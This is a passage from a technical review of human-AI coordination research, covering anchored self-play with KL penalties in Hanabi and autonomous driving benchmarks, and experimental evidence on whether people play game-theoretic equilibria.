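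Hu and colleagues offer a rough comparison with piKL3. Methods without human data scored around 16 with a cloned human partner, while piKL3 and the baseline scored around 23 with a similar, slightly weaker one. However, the baseline had trained with that same clone and piKL3 with a model built from the same games, so unlike the other methods, both had already trained with the test partner or one like it.

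### A benchmark with simulated people

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, introduced in 2025, makes this comparison fairer by testing every agent with the same human proxies. Its organisers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players use the H-Group conventions. They cloned policies from these games and then improved them through anchored self-play, minimising

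(1 − λ) L(π) + λ KL(π_BC ‖ π),

where L is the ordinary self-play loss. This is the forward KL penalty. Since λ divides the weight between the two terms, its values are not comparable with piKL3's. The organisers trained two proxies for each number of players, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

Before anchored self-play, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. Afterward, every proxy lost fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies scored 22.55 and 22.97, and the three-player proxies scored 20.88 and 21.21.

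To test whether the penalty was necessary, the organisers trained several two-player agents from one clone, varying only λ. The clone predicted 67.4% of moves in unseen human games.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

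With λ = 0, the agent played well and reliably with copies of itself but badly with the clone, and it lost about half of the clone's predictive accuracy. Human-initialised agents in Diplomacy lost much of their accuracy in the same way. In Hanabi, a small penalty prevented most of the loss and a moderate one also produced perfect games most often, but a very large one preserved the clone's mistakes.

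Unpenalised training can also fail. In a separate test with the proxies' own settings, the organisers again set λ to 0, and the agents' scores collapsed and recovered only slowly. A three-player agent trained this way scored 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with two proxies. The original clone scored 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, because it used the same conventions as the proxies but was too unreliable to follow them without their help.

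The organisers keep the proxies and most of the data private so that nobody can tailor an agent to them. They released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and trained their own agents on 1,000 of each. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies for each number of players. The table shows average scores on the leaderboard at publication; later entries are on the challenge's website.

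| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Written description | 9.91 | 14.62 |
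| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For comparison:* best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *For comparison:* the proxies with each other | All games | 22.76 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting. The organisers had no three-player version of the off-belief agent to test.

Off-belief learning beat every agent that used the released two-player games. With all the games, however, a best response to a clone beat off-belief learning with a score of 22.59. Whether using human data works better than off-belief learning therefore depends on how much data there is. In this test, human data began to give better results somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 games.

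The clone trained on the small dataset of a thousand games scored only 2.12 with the proxies, but an agent trained to play with that clone scored 19.41, about 9 points more than ordinary self-play. The agent apparently picked up much of the convention this way, even though the dataset was too small to learn Hanabi from. Anchored self-play with the same data worked much less well, probably because the penalty tied the agent's own moves to a poor anchor.

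The challenge also has an optional test of how well agents predict human moves. The clone came first and anchored self-play second. The best response to the clone came second to last, so an agent can evidently play well with people without playing like them.

### How human are the proxies?

These rankings matter only if the proxies respond to an agent as people would. As evidence, the organisers report that the proxies play well with the clones, predict 63% of human moves in two-player games, give hints roughly as often as people do, and have roughly as much information about the cards they play. In one game the organisers checked move by move, 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions.

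Some of this evidence is circular. Each proxy started as a clone and was penalized for moving away from it, so we should expect the two to play well together. An agent trained on the same data with the same kind of penalty may share the proxies' departures from human play, and this would count as good coordination in the test. The best response trained on all the games scored almost as high with the proxies as they did with each other, but some of that score may come from their shared origin rather than an ability to play with people.

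The leaderboard shows that circularity doesn't guarantee anchored agents a good result. The method used to train the proxies came fifth among the two-player entries when trained on only the released games. Off-belief learning won without any human data, so its score can't come from copying the same games.

But the proxies may favour off-belief learning for another reason. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the ones that only people use, such as the finesse, in which a player plays a card after a hint about a different one. They tested their own clones, not the challenge's private proxies. If the proxies also lack these conventions, an off-belief agent paired with them never has to understand a finesse, and its score of 21.04 would overstate how well it plays with people from hanab.live.

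The organisers' checks would probably miss this. In the released two-player games, fewer than 2% of plays come immediately after a hint to a different card, which is roughly one play every two games, or less than 1% of all moves. A proxy that never responded correctly to these hints could lose less than a percentage point of accuracy, and the averages for hints and card knowledge would hardly change.

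The full dataset also contains no games with a score of zero, so the proxies learned only from teams that kept at least one life. The average two-player score was 23.09, compared with 18.52 in Fukushima and Puphal's less selective sample from the same site. Beginners, who struggled with expert partners in Hu and colleagues' trial, are probably rare in the data. The proxies represent successful players from one community with a taught set of conventions, so a high score with them is weak evidence of how well an agent would play with the more varied players on BoardGameArena.

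Testing an agent with a proxy also doesn't show whether people would want to play with the agent again. Siu, Peña and colleagues asked people about this and recorded their scores in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary, people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones even though the scores were similar. The challenge's organisers write that the ultimate validation of the proxies requires people to play with them.

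## Driving: how much human data self-play needs

Driving is a mixed-motive game, because each driver would rather the other waited. Suppose two drivers approach a gap that only one car can fit through. If one goes and the other waits, the driver who goes scores 1 and the one who waits scores 0.9. If both wait, they score 0.8 each, and if both go, they crash and score −1 each. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other waits, and people choose between these two outcomes with conventions such as giving way to whoever arrived first. With these payoffs, a driver should go only if they are more than about 90% sure that the other will wait.

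Practicing with copies of itself can make an agent too sure of how other drivers will react. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that self-play agents may drive much closer together than people would find comfortable, because every other car reacts as they would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might even learn to drive in reverse or sideways.

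### Designing rewards, copying people or anchoring self-play

One remedy is to write the expected behaviour into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025, does this without any recorded driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it needed nine individually tuned reward terms, plus randomised training conditions, to produce cautious, natural-looking driving. Its best-known result, cited in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), is more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road events.

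That result comes from self-play, so it shows that GIGAFLOW's agents coordinate with each other, not with people. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the agents trained only on synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that even the pedestrians followed the same dynamics as the cars. The approach may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with a modified training process, which did not reach the original's performance.

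Large-scale imitation avoids reward design by training a model to predict recorded traffic. Most of the studies below use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 500,000 training scenes of nine seconds each. As with other behavioral cloning, though, the training data contains few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

Anchored self-play needs human data only for the anchor. *TerraZero* objects that the anchor ties the agent to recorded driving, when self-play could explore beyond it. How serious this objection is depends on how strong the anchor has to be and how much data it needs.

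### Two earlier anchored agents

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a forward KL penalty. Their method, human-regularised PPO, minimises

(1 − λ) L_PPO(π) + λ KL(τ‖π),

with λ = 0.06. The anchor τ is a clone of 30 minutes of driving, taken from 200 scenes. The agents practised in the same 200 scenes and earned 1 point for reaching their goal and nothing otherwise.

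In those scenes, and in traffic made up of copies, 93% of the agents reached their goals and 3% collided. A harder test used 10,000 new scenes in which the agent controlled one vehicle and the others repeated their recorded movements:

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Unanchored self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

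Adding the anchor to self-play almost halved collisions, but only brought them down to the clone's rate. It also made the agent leave the road more often. The simulator was slow, so training stopped before performance levelled off, and the method can probably do better than this test shows.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small clone with a large traffic model trained on the Waymo data. The model uses the whole scene to estimate how likely each agent is to take each action, while each agent observes only its surroundings. The penalty is the reverse KL, and a separate reward favours actions that are likely under the model. Nearly all the improvement in realism came from the penalty, since the extra reward on its own did not make the driving more realistic.

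After a billion simulated steps, the agents scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism benchmark. Plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and the best imitation model 0.766. Even with a weak anchor, a small traffic model that scored only 0.636 itself, the agents reached 0.732. But the benchmark measures similarity to what the recorded drivers did, which can differ from sensible driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and an agent got a low score for continuing along the road.

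### Thirty minutes of recordings and 63 years of practice

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an anchor needs, which neither of those studies did. In their method, which they call spiced self-play, an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It gets no reward for staying in a lane, keeping a distance or driving smoothly.

They first cloned anchors from about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They used only the path of the Waymo car that recorded each scene, because its sensors track other vehicles less accurately. An expert drove that car manually, so the anchors represent professional drivers rather than the general public.

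They then trained a new policy from scratch to minimise

L_PPO(θ) + λ E[KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o))],

where o is what an agent observes and λ = 0.075. The average covers situations that come up in the agent's own practice, so the clone also guides it in places where the recorded drivers never went. The policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian during training, whereas in Chang and colleagues' main experiment the pedestrians and cyclists had followed recordings. Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

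The table shows results from 10,000 new scenes in which everyone but the agent followed a recording. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The imitation model is SMART, a leading traffic model.

| Training | Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
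| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 10 minutes | 32.0% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 3 hours | 11.4% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Imitation | 30 hours | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
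| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate for imitation learning on 2,500 times as many scenes. More data barely changed the at-fault rate. The table gives the unanchored agent's rate as 2.1%. One passage in the study's appendix gives it as 0.5–1%, which would remove most of the gain, but a separate count of 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes supports the table's figure.

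The anchor made other results worse. Off-road events roughly doubled, regardless of the amount of data. This may be partly because the agents copied the recordings faithfully. When the simulator replayed the human drivers' actions, rounded to the nearest action available to the agent, 1.2% of the trips also crossed a road edge.

Total collisions rose with 10 minutes of data because collisions where the agent was not at fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. In these collisions, calculated by subtracting at-fault collisions from the total, another vehicle typically hit the agent from behind or from the side. With 30 minutes of data, the rate was 1.3%, still about twice the unanchored rate.

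Because of these drawbacks, the share of trips that reached the goal without a collision or off-road event hardly improved. It was 96.7% without an anchor, 94.1% with 10 minutes of data, 96.8% with 30 minutes and 97.6% with 30 hours. Only the drop at 10 minutes is clearly larger than the study's margins of error. The case for using 30 minutes of data therefore depends on which failures the anchor prevents rather than how many.

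Self-play's advantage over imitation also depended on the test. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the self-play agent with 30 minutes of human data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6%, and the imitation model with 52 days had 2.7%. The imitation model had slightly fewer collisions in total, 5.4% against 6.0%. When every vehicle used the same policy, self-play had a clearer advantage. The imitation model collided in 6.1% of cases and the self-play agent in 0.2%, probably because only the self-play agent had trained with vehicles that reacted to it.

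The study also did not compare spiced self-play with GIGAFLOW or any other agent trained with a carefully designed reward. It shows that adding a little human data improves on a very simple reward, but a better reward might have produced the same improvement.

Training used more human data than the 30 minutes, because the starting positions and goals came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate in the 200 difficult scenes fell from 34.6% for an agent that had practised in 10 scenes to 5.9% after 1,000 and 2.6% after 50,000. Scene records are cheaper to collect than detailed driving data, but they still come from watching traffic.

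### What replayed traffic can test

A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does. If the agent slows down where the original driver didn't, the car behind will hit it, although a person would have braked. This probably explains many of the collisions that were not the agent's fault, and it is why Cornelisse and colleagues emphasise the at-fault rate. However, an agent that brakes for no reason can cause a crash without being counted as at fault.

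Replay therefore tests whether an agent fits into traffic that has already happened. It can't show two drivers adjusting to each other, for instance when one edges forward and the other lets them in. An agent can also specialise in replay. The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against recordings had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3% with recordings, lower than any in the table, but 0.8–1.2% with copies of themselves.

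A second test replaced the recordings with the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap from the vehicle ahead. The steering simply follows the centre of the lane. Cornelisse and colleagues ran each of the 200 difficult scenes ten times:

| Human data in the anchor | At-fault, replayed drivers | At-fault, reactive drivers | Trips without failure, replayed | Trips without failure, reactive |
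|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unanchored) | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

The at-fault rates have margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the ten runs of each scene are not independent. With reactive drivers, the anchor's benefit is smaller and less consistent. The agent with 3 hours of data was barely better than the unanchored one, and 30 minutes of data did not increase the share of trips without failure. These drivers respond to the agent, which removes the most artificial rear-end collisions, but they do not negotiate or follow human conventions beyond staying in lane and keeping their distance. Neither test can replace testing the agent with human drivers, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already suggested doing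 more safely in virtual reality.

### A convention or just caution?

An anchor could reduce collisions by teaching the agent what other drivers expect, or simply by making it drive more carefully. Much of the evidence suggests more careful driving. Unanchored agents took 38 steps on average to finish a scene, and anchored agents took 64. The training algorithm discounts rewards by 1% per step, so reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. By a rough calculation, the faster trip is worth more even with a 10% risk of a collision. The simple reward therefore encourages rushing, and any penalty that slowed the agent down might have reduced collisions.

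The anchor also reduced collisions among copies, from 1.0% to 0.2% with 30 minutes of data. Copies already share a convention, so a better match with human conventions can't explain the drop.

The severity of collisions fits the same explanation. About 23% of the unanchored agent's at-fault collisions changed its velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% of the anchored agent's. These figures need checking, though, because the study reports a mean change of 2.1 metres per second for the unanchored agent, while its breakdown of velocity changes implies a mean of at least 2.6.

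Some of the gain may still come from human conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored agents yield at intersections and avoid cutting in. These agents also stayed closer to the recorded drivers' paths, with an average sideways error of 1.3 metres, compared with 2.4 metres for the unanchored agents. But they attribute most of the unanchored agents' larger error to swerving around other cars, which a slower agent would need to do less. The study did not include an unanchored agent trained with an extra penalty for speed, which would help separate the effect of human conventions from that of lower speed.

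The experiment barely tests the most familiar driving convention, which side of the road to use. In a recorded scene, a car already starts on the correct side and usually has its goal there, so even an unanchored agent has little reason to cross over. In the OSP traffic grid, 20 observed moves were enough to settle the choice of side. Thirty minutes of driving contains about 18,000 steps, so most of that data must contribute to something other than this choice.

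### From Boston to Singapore

Moving an agent to a country that drives on the other side should be a better test of conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from recordings in Boston, where people keep right, and tested it in Singapore, where they keep left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of trials. In some scenes, two cars it controlled drifted to their right and collided head-on.

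They then trained it by self-play on a map of Singapore, with the Boston clone as the anchor and no recordings from Singapore. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when they stopped training, and the cars kept left. The anchor came from drivers who keep right, so the cars can't have learned this from it. The map includes the direction of traffic in each lane, which the simulator used to generate starting positions and goals. This and the penalties for crashing were enough to outweigh the anchor.

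Driving on the wrong side was also only a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the map so that Singapore's traffic kept right, the Boston clone's success rate rose by less than 2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from no longer driving off the narrower, unfamiliar roads. Off-road failures fell from 36% of trials to 1%, while failures with a collision fell from 4% to under 1%.

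The anchor mainly preserved the style of human driving. Without it, self-play in Singapore succeeded 99% of the time but scored only about 0.65–0.70 for realism, compared with about 0.76 with the anchor. Agents from separate anchored runs also drove as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues credit the anchor, but they don't report the same test for unanchored agents, and the shared map could also explain the result.

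To test whether human data can determine which side of the road agents drive on, researchers would have to remove that information from the map. They could delete the lane directions, place starting positions and goals on both sides at random, and train some agents with a Boston anchor and others with a Singapore anchor. If each group drove on the side used in its anchor's city, the human data would have determined the equilibrium. Subtler habits, such as how readily drivers let others merge, would be harder to test. Maps don't record them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture local driving culture well.

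## Do people play an equilibrium?

Choosing the equilibrium that best fits human data makes sense only if the people who produced the data were at least roughly playing an equilibrium. We can distinguish three versions of this assumption.

The strongest version of the claim is that people play an exact equilibrium. Searching directly for the best-fitting equilibrium requires this version, because a single move in the data that belongs to no equilibrium gives every candidate a likelihood of zero.

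A weaker version is that people play an equilibrium with errors. The usual formal model is quantal response equilibrium, where players favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. It needs a rule for how errors depend on payoffs. *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2008) cites a proof that quantal response can explain any data if errors can follow any distribution. Researchers therefore nearly always use the logit rule, the exponential formula given earlier for a uniform anchor.

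The weakest version of the claim that people play an equilibrium is that their behaviour is regular enough to predict. Behavioural cloning and training a best response to a clone require only this regularity.

### First attempts at an unfamiliar game

The best-known laboratory test of coordination in groups comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. In dollars, each person earned

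0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

If everyone chooses 7, each person earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever that effort is. Someone who alone chooses a higher effort pays for it without raising the group's minimum, and someone who alone chooses a lower effort loses more from the lower minimum than they save.

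*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of players chose effort level 7 in the first round, 2% chose 1, and the rest chose something in between. These choices were not an equilibrium, because anyone above their group's minimum would have earned more by choosing that minimum. We could not have learned this from one person's choice, since every effort level belongs to some equilibrium.

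People may also reject an equilibrium knowingly. Colman and colleagues gave 81 people five games in which each player had three options. Each game had only one equilibrium, and another outcome paid both players more. In one game, players got £8 each if both chose C and £6 each if both chose E, which was the equilibrium. If one chose E and the other C, the E player got £9 and the C player £5. In this game, 86% chose C and 7% chose E. Across the five games, between 53% and 86% chose the jointly better option.

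In every game, at least three quarters of the people who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. They could have got a higher payoff by switching, so mistaken beliefs do not explain their choice. Colman and colleagues interpret it as team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for the pair and then do their part. Wording also affects choices. In games with a similar structure, 59% chose the jointly best option in a story about raising money for charity, compared with 22% in a story about poker.

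Team reasoning is a problem for the equilibrium assumption in mixed-motive games such as Diplomacy and driving. But in a common-payoff game, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would help both. Team reasoning is therefore a reason to expect people in common-payoff games to aim for the best equilibrium they know of, though it doesn't determine which one they choose when several are equally good.

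Focal points can help people coordinate, to some extent. In experiments that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published in 1994, some people answered open questions, such as naming a flower, however they liked, while others tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The second group agreed much more often. Many of them still missed the most popular answer and would have done better by switching to it, so their behaviour was not an equilibrium, although it was regular and related to one.

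### Models of how people reason

Level-k models replace equilibrium with a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. When researchers fit these models to data, they classify most people as level 1 or 2 and few as level 0, which mainly describes how players expect others to behave.

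The idea of level-k reasoning came partly from guessing games. In one such game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects an average of 33 and picks 22. Rosemarie Nagel found in 1995 that nobody in her guessing games started at the equilibrium, and that guesses clustered around steps like these. Random errors around an equilibrium would not produce these clusters.

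Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, but each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. A Poisson distribution with one adjustable number sets how common each level is.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared these models on the first-round choices in five games by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Three were the minimum-effort game, a version where effort cost nothing, and a version played in pairs. In the other two, payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine. People lost money for being far from the median in one of these games, and earned nothing unless they matched it exactly in the other.

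Their results are log-likelihoods. The table converts these to the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the choices people made, using the better-fitting of two versions of each model. Random guessing would score 14%. The last column shows the score of a model that matched the actual choice frequencies exactly.

| Game | Best equilibrium, with errors | Quantal response | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Highest possible |
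|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group minimum | 17% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| Group minimum, free effort | 33% | 29% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Minimum in pairs | 15% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| Median, penalty for distance | 18% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Median, exact match only | 21% | 22% | 25% | 21% | 34% |

The "best equilibrium" model assumes that people expect everyone to choose 7 and respond to that expectation with logit errors. It did better in seven of ten comparisons with level-k and cognitive hierarchy, though some margins were tiny. Level-k did no better than guessing in the group minimum game. A level-1 player there expects at least 13 others to choose at random. One of them will almost certainly choose 1, so the player should choose 1 too, but hardly anyone did. The version in the table treats the other players as one person and predicts an effort of 4, which was not much better.

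These results measure fit, because Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated each model's parameters from the same choices. They note that level-k and cognitive hierarchy usually fitted better than quantal response in earlier studies of other games, and that the choice between models should not depend on these five games alone.

Manning and Horton tested predictions on new data from 4,500 people, who each played one of the 1,500 unfamiliar games mentioned earlier. On average, their language-model agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model. If those two averages are comparable, cognitive hierarchy predicted slightly worse than equilibrium. Level-k reasoning was still useful, because the agents' prompts described different depths of strategic thinking and the language model worked out what each would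 mean in a new game.

Labels cause another difficulty. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden reported in 2014 that a level-k model could not explain how people played three kinds of game with the same set of labelled options. Players tried to match each other's choices, avoid matching, or hide from a seeker. None of these theories can safely replace data about the game in question.

### What repetition changes

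Conventions form over many encounters, so first attempts are a harsh test of whether people play an equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had people repeat most of their games about ten times and announced the minimum or median choice after each round. Large groups in the minimum-effort game drifted toward an effort of 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. Groups in the median games always settled on the equilibrium that matched their first-round median. Pairs in the minimum-effort game, who changed partners every round, converged very slowly, with little or no trend.

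Crawford explains these differences with a model in which people adjust toward the latest result but are unsure what the others will do, which adds random variation to their choices. In a large group, the minimum depends on whoever happens to choose lowest. If 15 people aim for 5 and one happens to choose 4, the minimum is 4, and next round most people aim lower. One unusual choice barely changes a median, so the group stays near where it started. The uncertainty disappears as people learn to predict each other, but by then it has affected which equilibrium they reach.

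The evidence for the drift to 1 is consistent but comes from only seven independent groups, as Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out. Crawford reports that many related experiments had similar results.

So even when people reach an equilibrium, we may need a non-equilibrium model of their first moves to predict which one. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) make this argument in general in *Strategic Thinking*. A small change in the setting can also change which equilibrium people reach. When people first had to bid in an auction for the right to play one of the median games, all eight groups reached the best equilibrium within five rounds. Without the auction, all six groups had settled on worse ones. A high bid made sense only for someone who expected high effort, so people could tell from the price what to expect from each other.

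Stag Hunt experiments show the same dependence on history. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people changed partners between rounds. People chose stag more often when it was less risky, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. Under the two sets of payoffs where stag was risk-dominant, 96% and 100% of people chose it by the eighth round. Under the other payoffs, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

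They also ran a new experiment in which people played 16 different Stag Hunts at once for 15 rounds. In one of these games, hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. People who played only one game hunted more than people who played it alongside the other 15. A model of human play may therefore predict badly if people's circumstances change, even when the rules and payoffs stay the same.

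Repetition is less effective at bringing people to an equilibrium when that equilibrium requires them to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose next move depends on the last result is predictable and can be exploited. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares language models with human data in which 36 of 90 people showed this dependence.

People can also match an equilibrium on average without playing it at any given moment. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2024), groups of five students played a five-option game for 360 rounds per session. The game had two equilibria, and the experimenters could make one of them unstable by adding rewards and taxes. Average play moved toward the equilibrium they had selected. When that equilibrium mixed three options equally, the students kept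 cycling through the options instead of choosing independently each round. The study had only 30 students, who each took part in several sessions.

### A Stag Hunt in which 60% of people hunt

Assuming that people play an exact equilibrium can lead to mistakes. For example, suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt, 0 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging, whatever the other player does. Suppose also that 60% of people in the data hunt.

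This is close to real behaviour. Three of the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues collected used payoffs that are equivalent after rescaling. Of the 110 players, 60% hunted in the first round and 56% in the eighth.

The game has three equilibria. Two of them, everyone hunting and everyone foraging, have a likelihood of zero because the record contains both actions. In the third, each player hunts with probability 75%, which makes hunting worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as foraging. This is the best-fitting exact equilibrium, but it gives each recorded choice a typical probability of 48%, slightly below the 50% from guessing at random.

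Quantal response does not help. With logit errors, the proportion p who hunt must satisfy

log(p/(1 − p)) = (4p − 3)/λ.

At p = 0.6 the left side is positive and the right side is negative, so no value of λ works. Level-k also fails, because a level-1 player expects their partner to choose by coin toss, values hunting at 2 and therefore forages, and all higher levels then forage too. A model in which people are certain their partner will hunt, but make errors in responding, gives 60% at λ ≈ 2.5. But this model can produce any proportion between 50% and 100% as λ varies, so matching one number is weak support for it.

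The table shows how different agents would do with a partner drawn from this population.

| Agent's policy | Agent earns | Partner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 3.00 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| Hunt 60% of the time, like the people | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Hunt 75% of the time, the fitted equilibrium | 2.55 | 3.00 | 5.55 |
| Always hunt | 2.40 | 3.60 | 6.00 |

An agent that plays the fitted equilibrium earns 2.55, which is less than it would earn by copying people and much less than the 3 it would earn by foraging. Assuming that people play an exact equilibrium overestimates how often they hunt and implies that the agent's own choice doesn't affect its expected payoff.

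Foraging is the agent's best choice only if its own payoff is all that matters. It leaves the partner with 1.20 and gives the pair the lowest total in the table. If the designer wants the pair to do well, as in a common-payoff game, the agent should always hunt. An agent that forages repeatedly may also teach its partners to forage, and they would then miss the 4 points each that they could get by hunting together.

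The 60% may also be an average over groups that behave differently. In the experiments with these payoffs, by the eighth round everyone hunted in some sessions and no one did in others. Those groups were playing exact equilibria, but pooling the data hid this. If 60% of groups always hunt and the rest never do, an agent that can tell which kind of group it has joined earns 3.6 on average by matching that group's behavior.

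### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

The defence of the equilibrium assumption is that the relevant people have experience. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road, for example, finds out at once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that people needn't reason their way to an equilibrium if they can learn from experience in a stable setting. Repeating whatever has worked well is usually enough, even for players who don't know they are in a game. Once a practice has settled, people should therefore have few opportunities to gain much by deviating from it.

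Methods with a soft anchor also tolerate some error. Suppose nobody in the record could gain more than ε by changing strategy while everyone else kept to the record. Copying the anchor τ incurs no penalty, so the penalised best response π must do at least as well:

u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ) ≥ u(τ).

Since u(π) is at most u(τ) + ε, we have KL(π‖τ) ≤ ε/λ. If ε is small, the agent's best reply stays close to human play.

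But this covers only the first reply. In self-play, the simulated partner also changes its strategy, so the changes can accumulate. In the Stag Hunt above, a player in the 60% population could gain 0.36 by foraging. With λ = 1, the first reply is to hunt 45% of the time, but self-play continues until both players hunt only 10% of the time. If 95% of people hunt, ε is 0.04, and self-play raises hunting to 98%. The record has to be near an equilibrium that learning returns to after small disturbances, but it doesn't have to be an exact equilibrium itself.

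People clearly play an equilibrium when they choose which side of the road to drive on. They also do so when they use everyday words, because a speaker who calls cats "dog" will soon be misunderstood. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's tests, trained agents play an equilibrium by design, so the tests are not evidence that people do.

It is less certain that finer driving habits are part of an equilibrium. A driver can follow too closely for years without an accident, so experience may never correct the habit. Drivers also care about speed, comfort and courtesy, so what looks like a mistake under a simulator's reward may be a good choice given their own goals.

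For Hanabi, we can estimate ε by training a best response. Hu and colleagues' best response scored about 3.5 points more with their clone of BoardGameArena players than the clone scored with itself, so the clone was not close to equilibrium. Some of that gap may come from the clone's own errors. Players on hanab.live, who are taught conventions, probably come closer. Anchored self-play could improve a clone of their play without moving far from it, as we would expect near an equilibrium.

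The defence applies poorly to Overcooked, because the people Carroll and colleagues recorded had little time to settle on a way of working together. It was therefore reasonable to drop the equilibrium assumption there.

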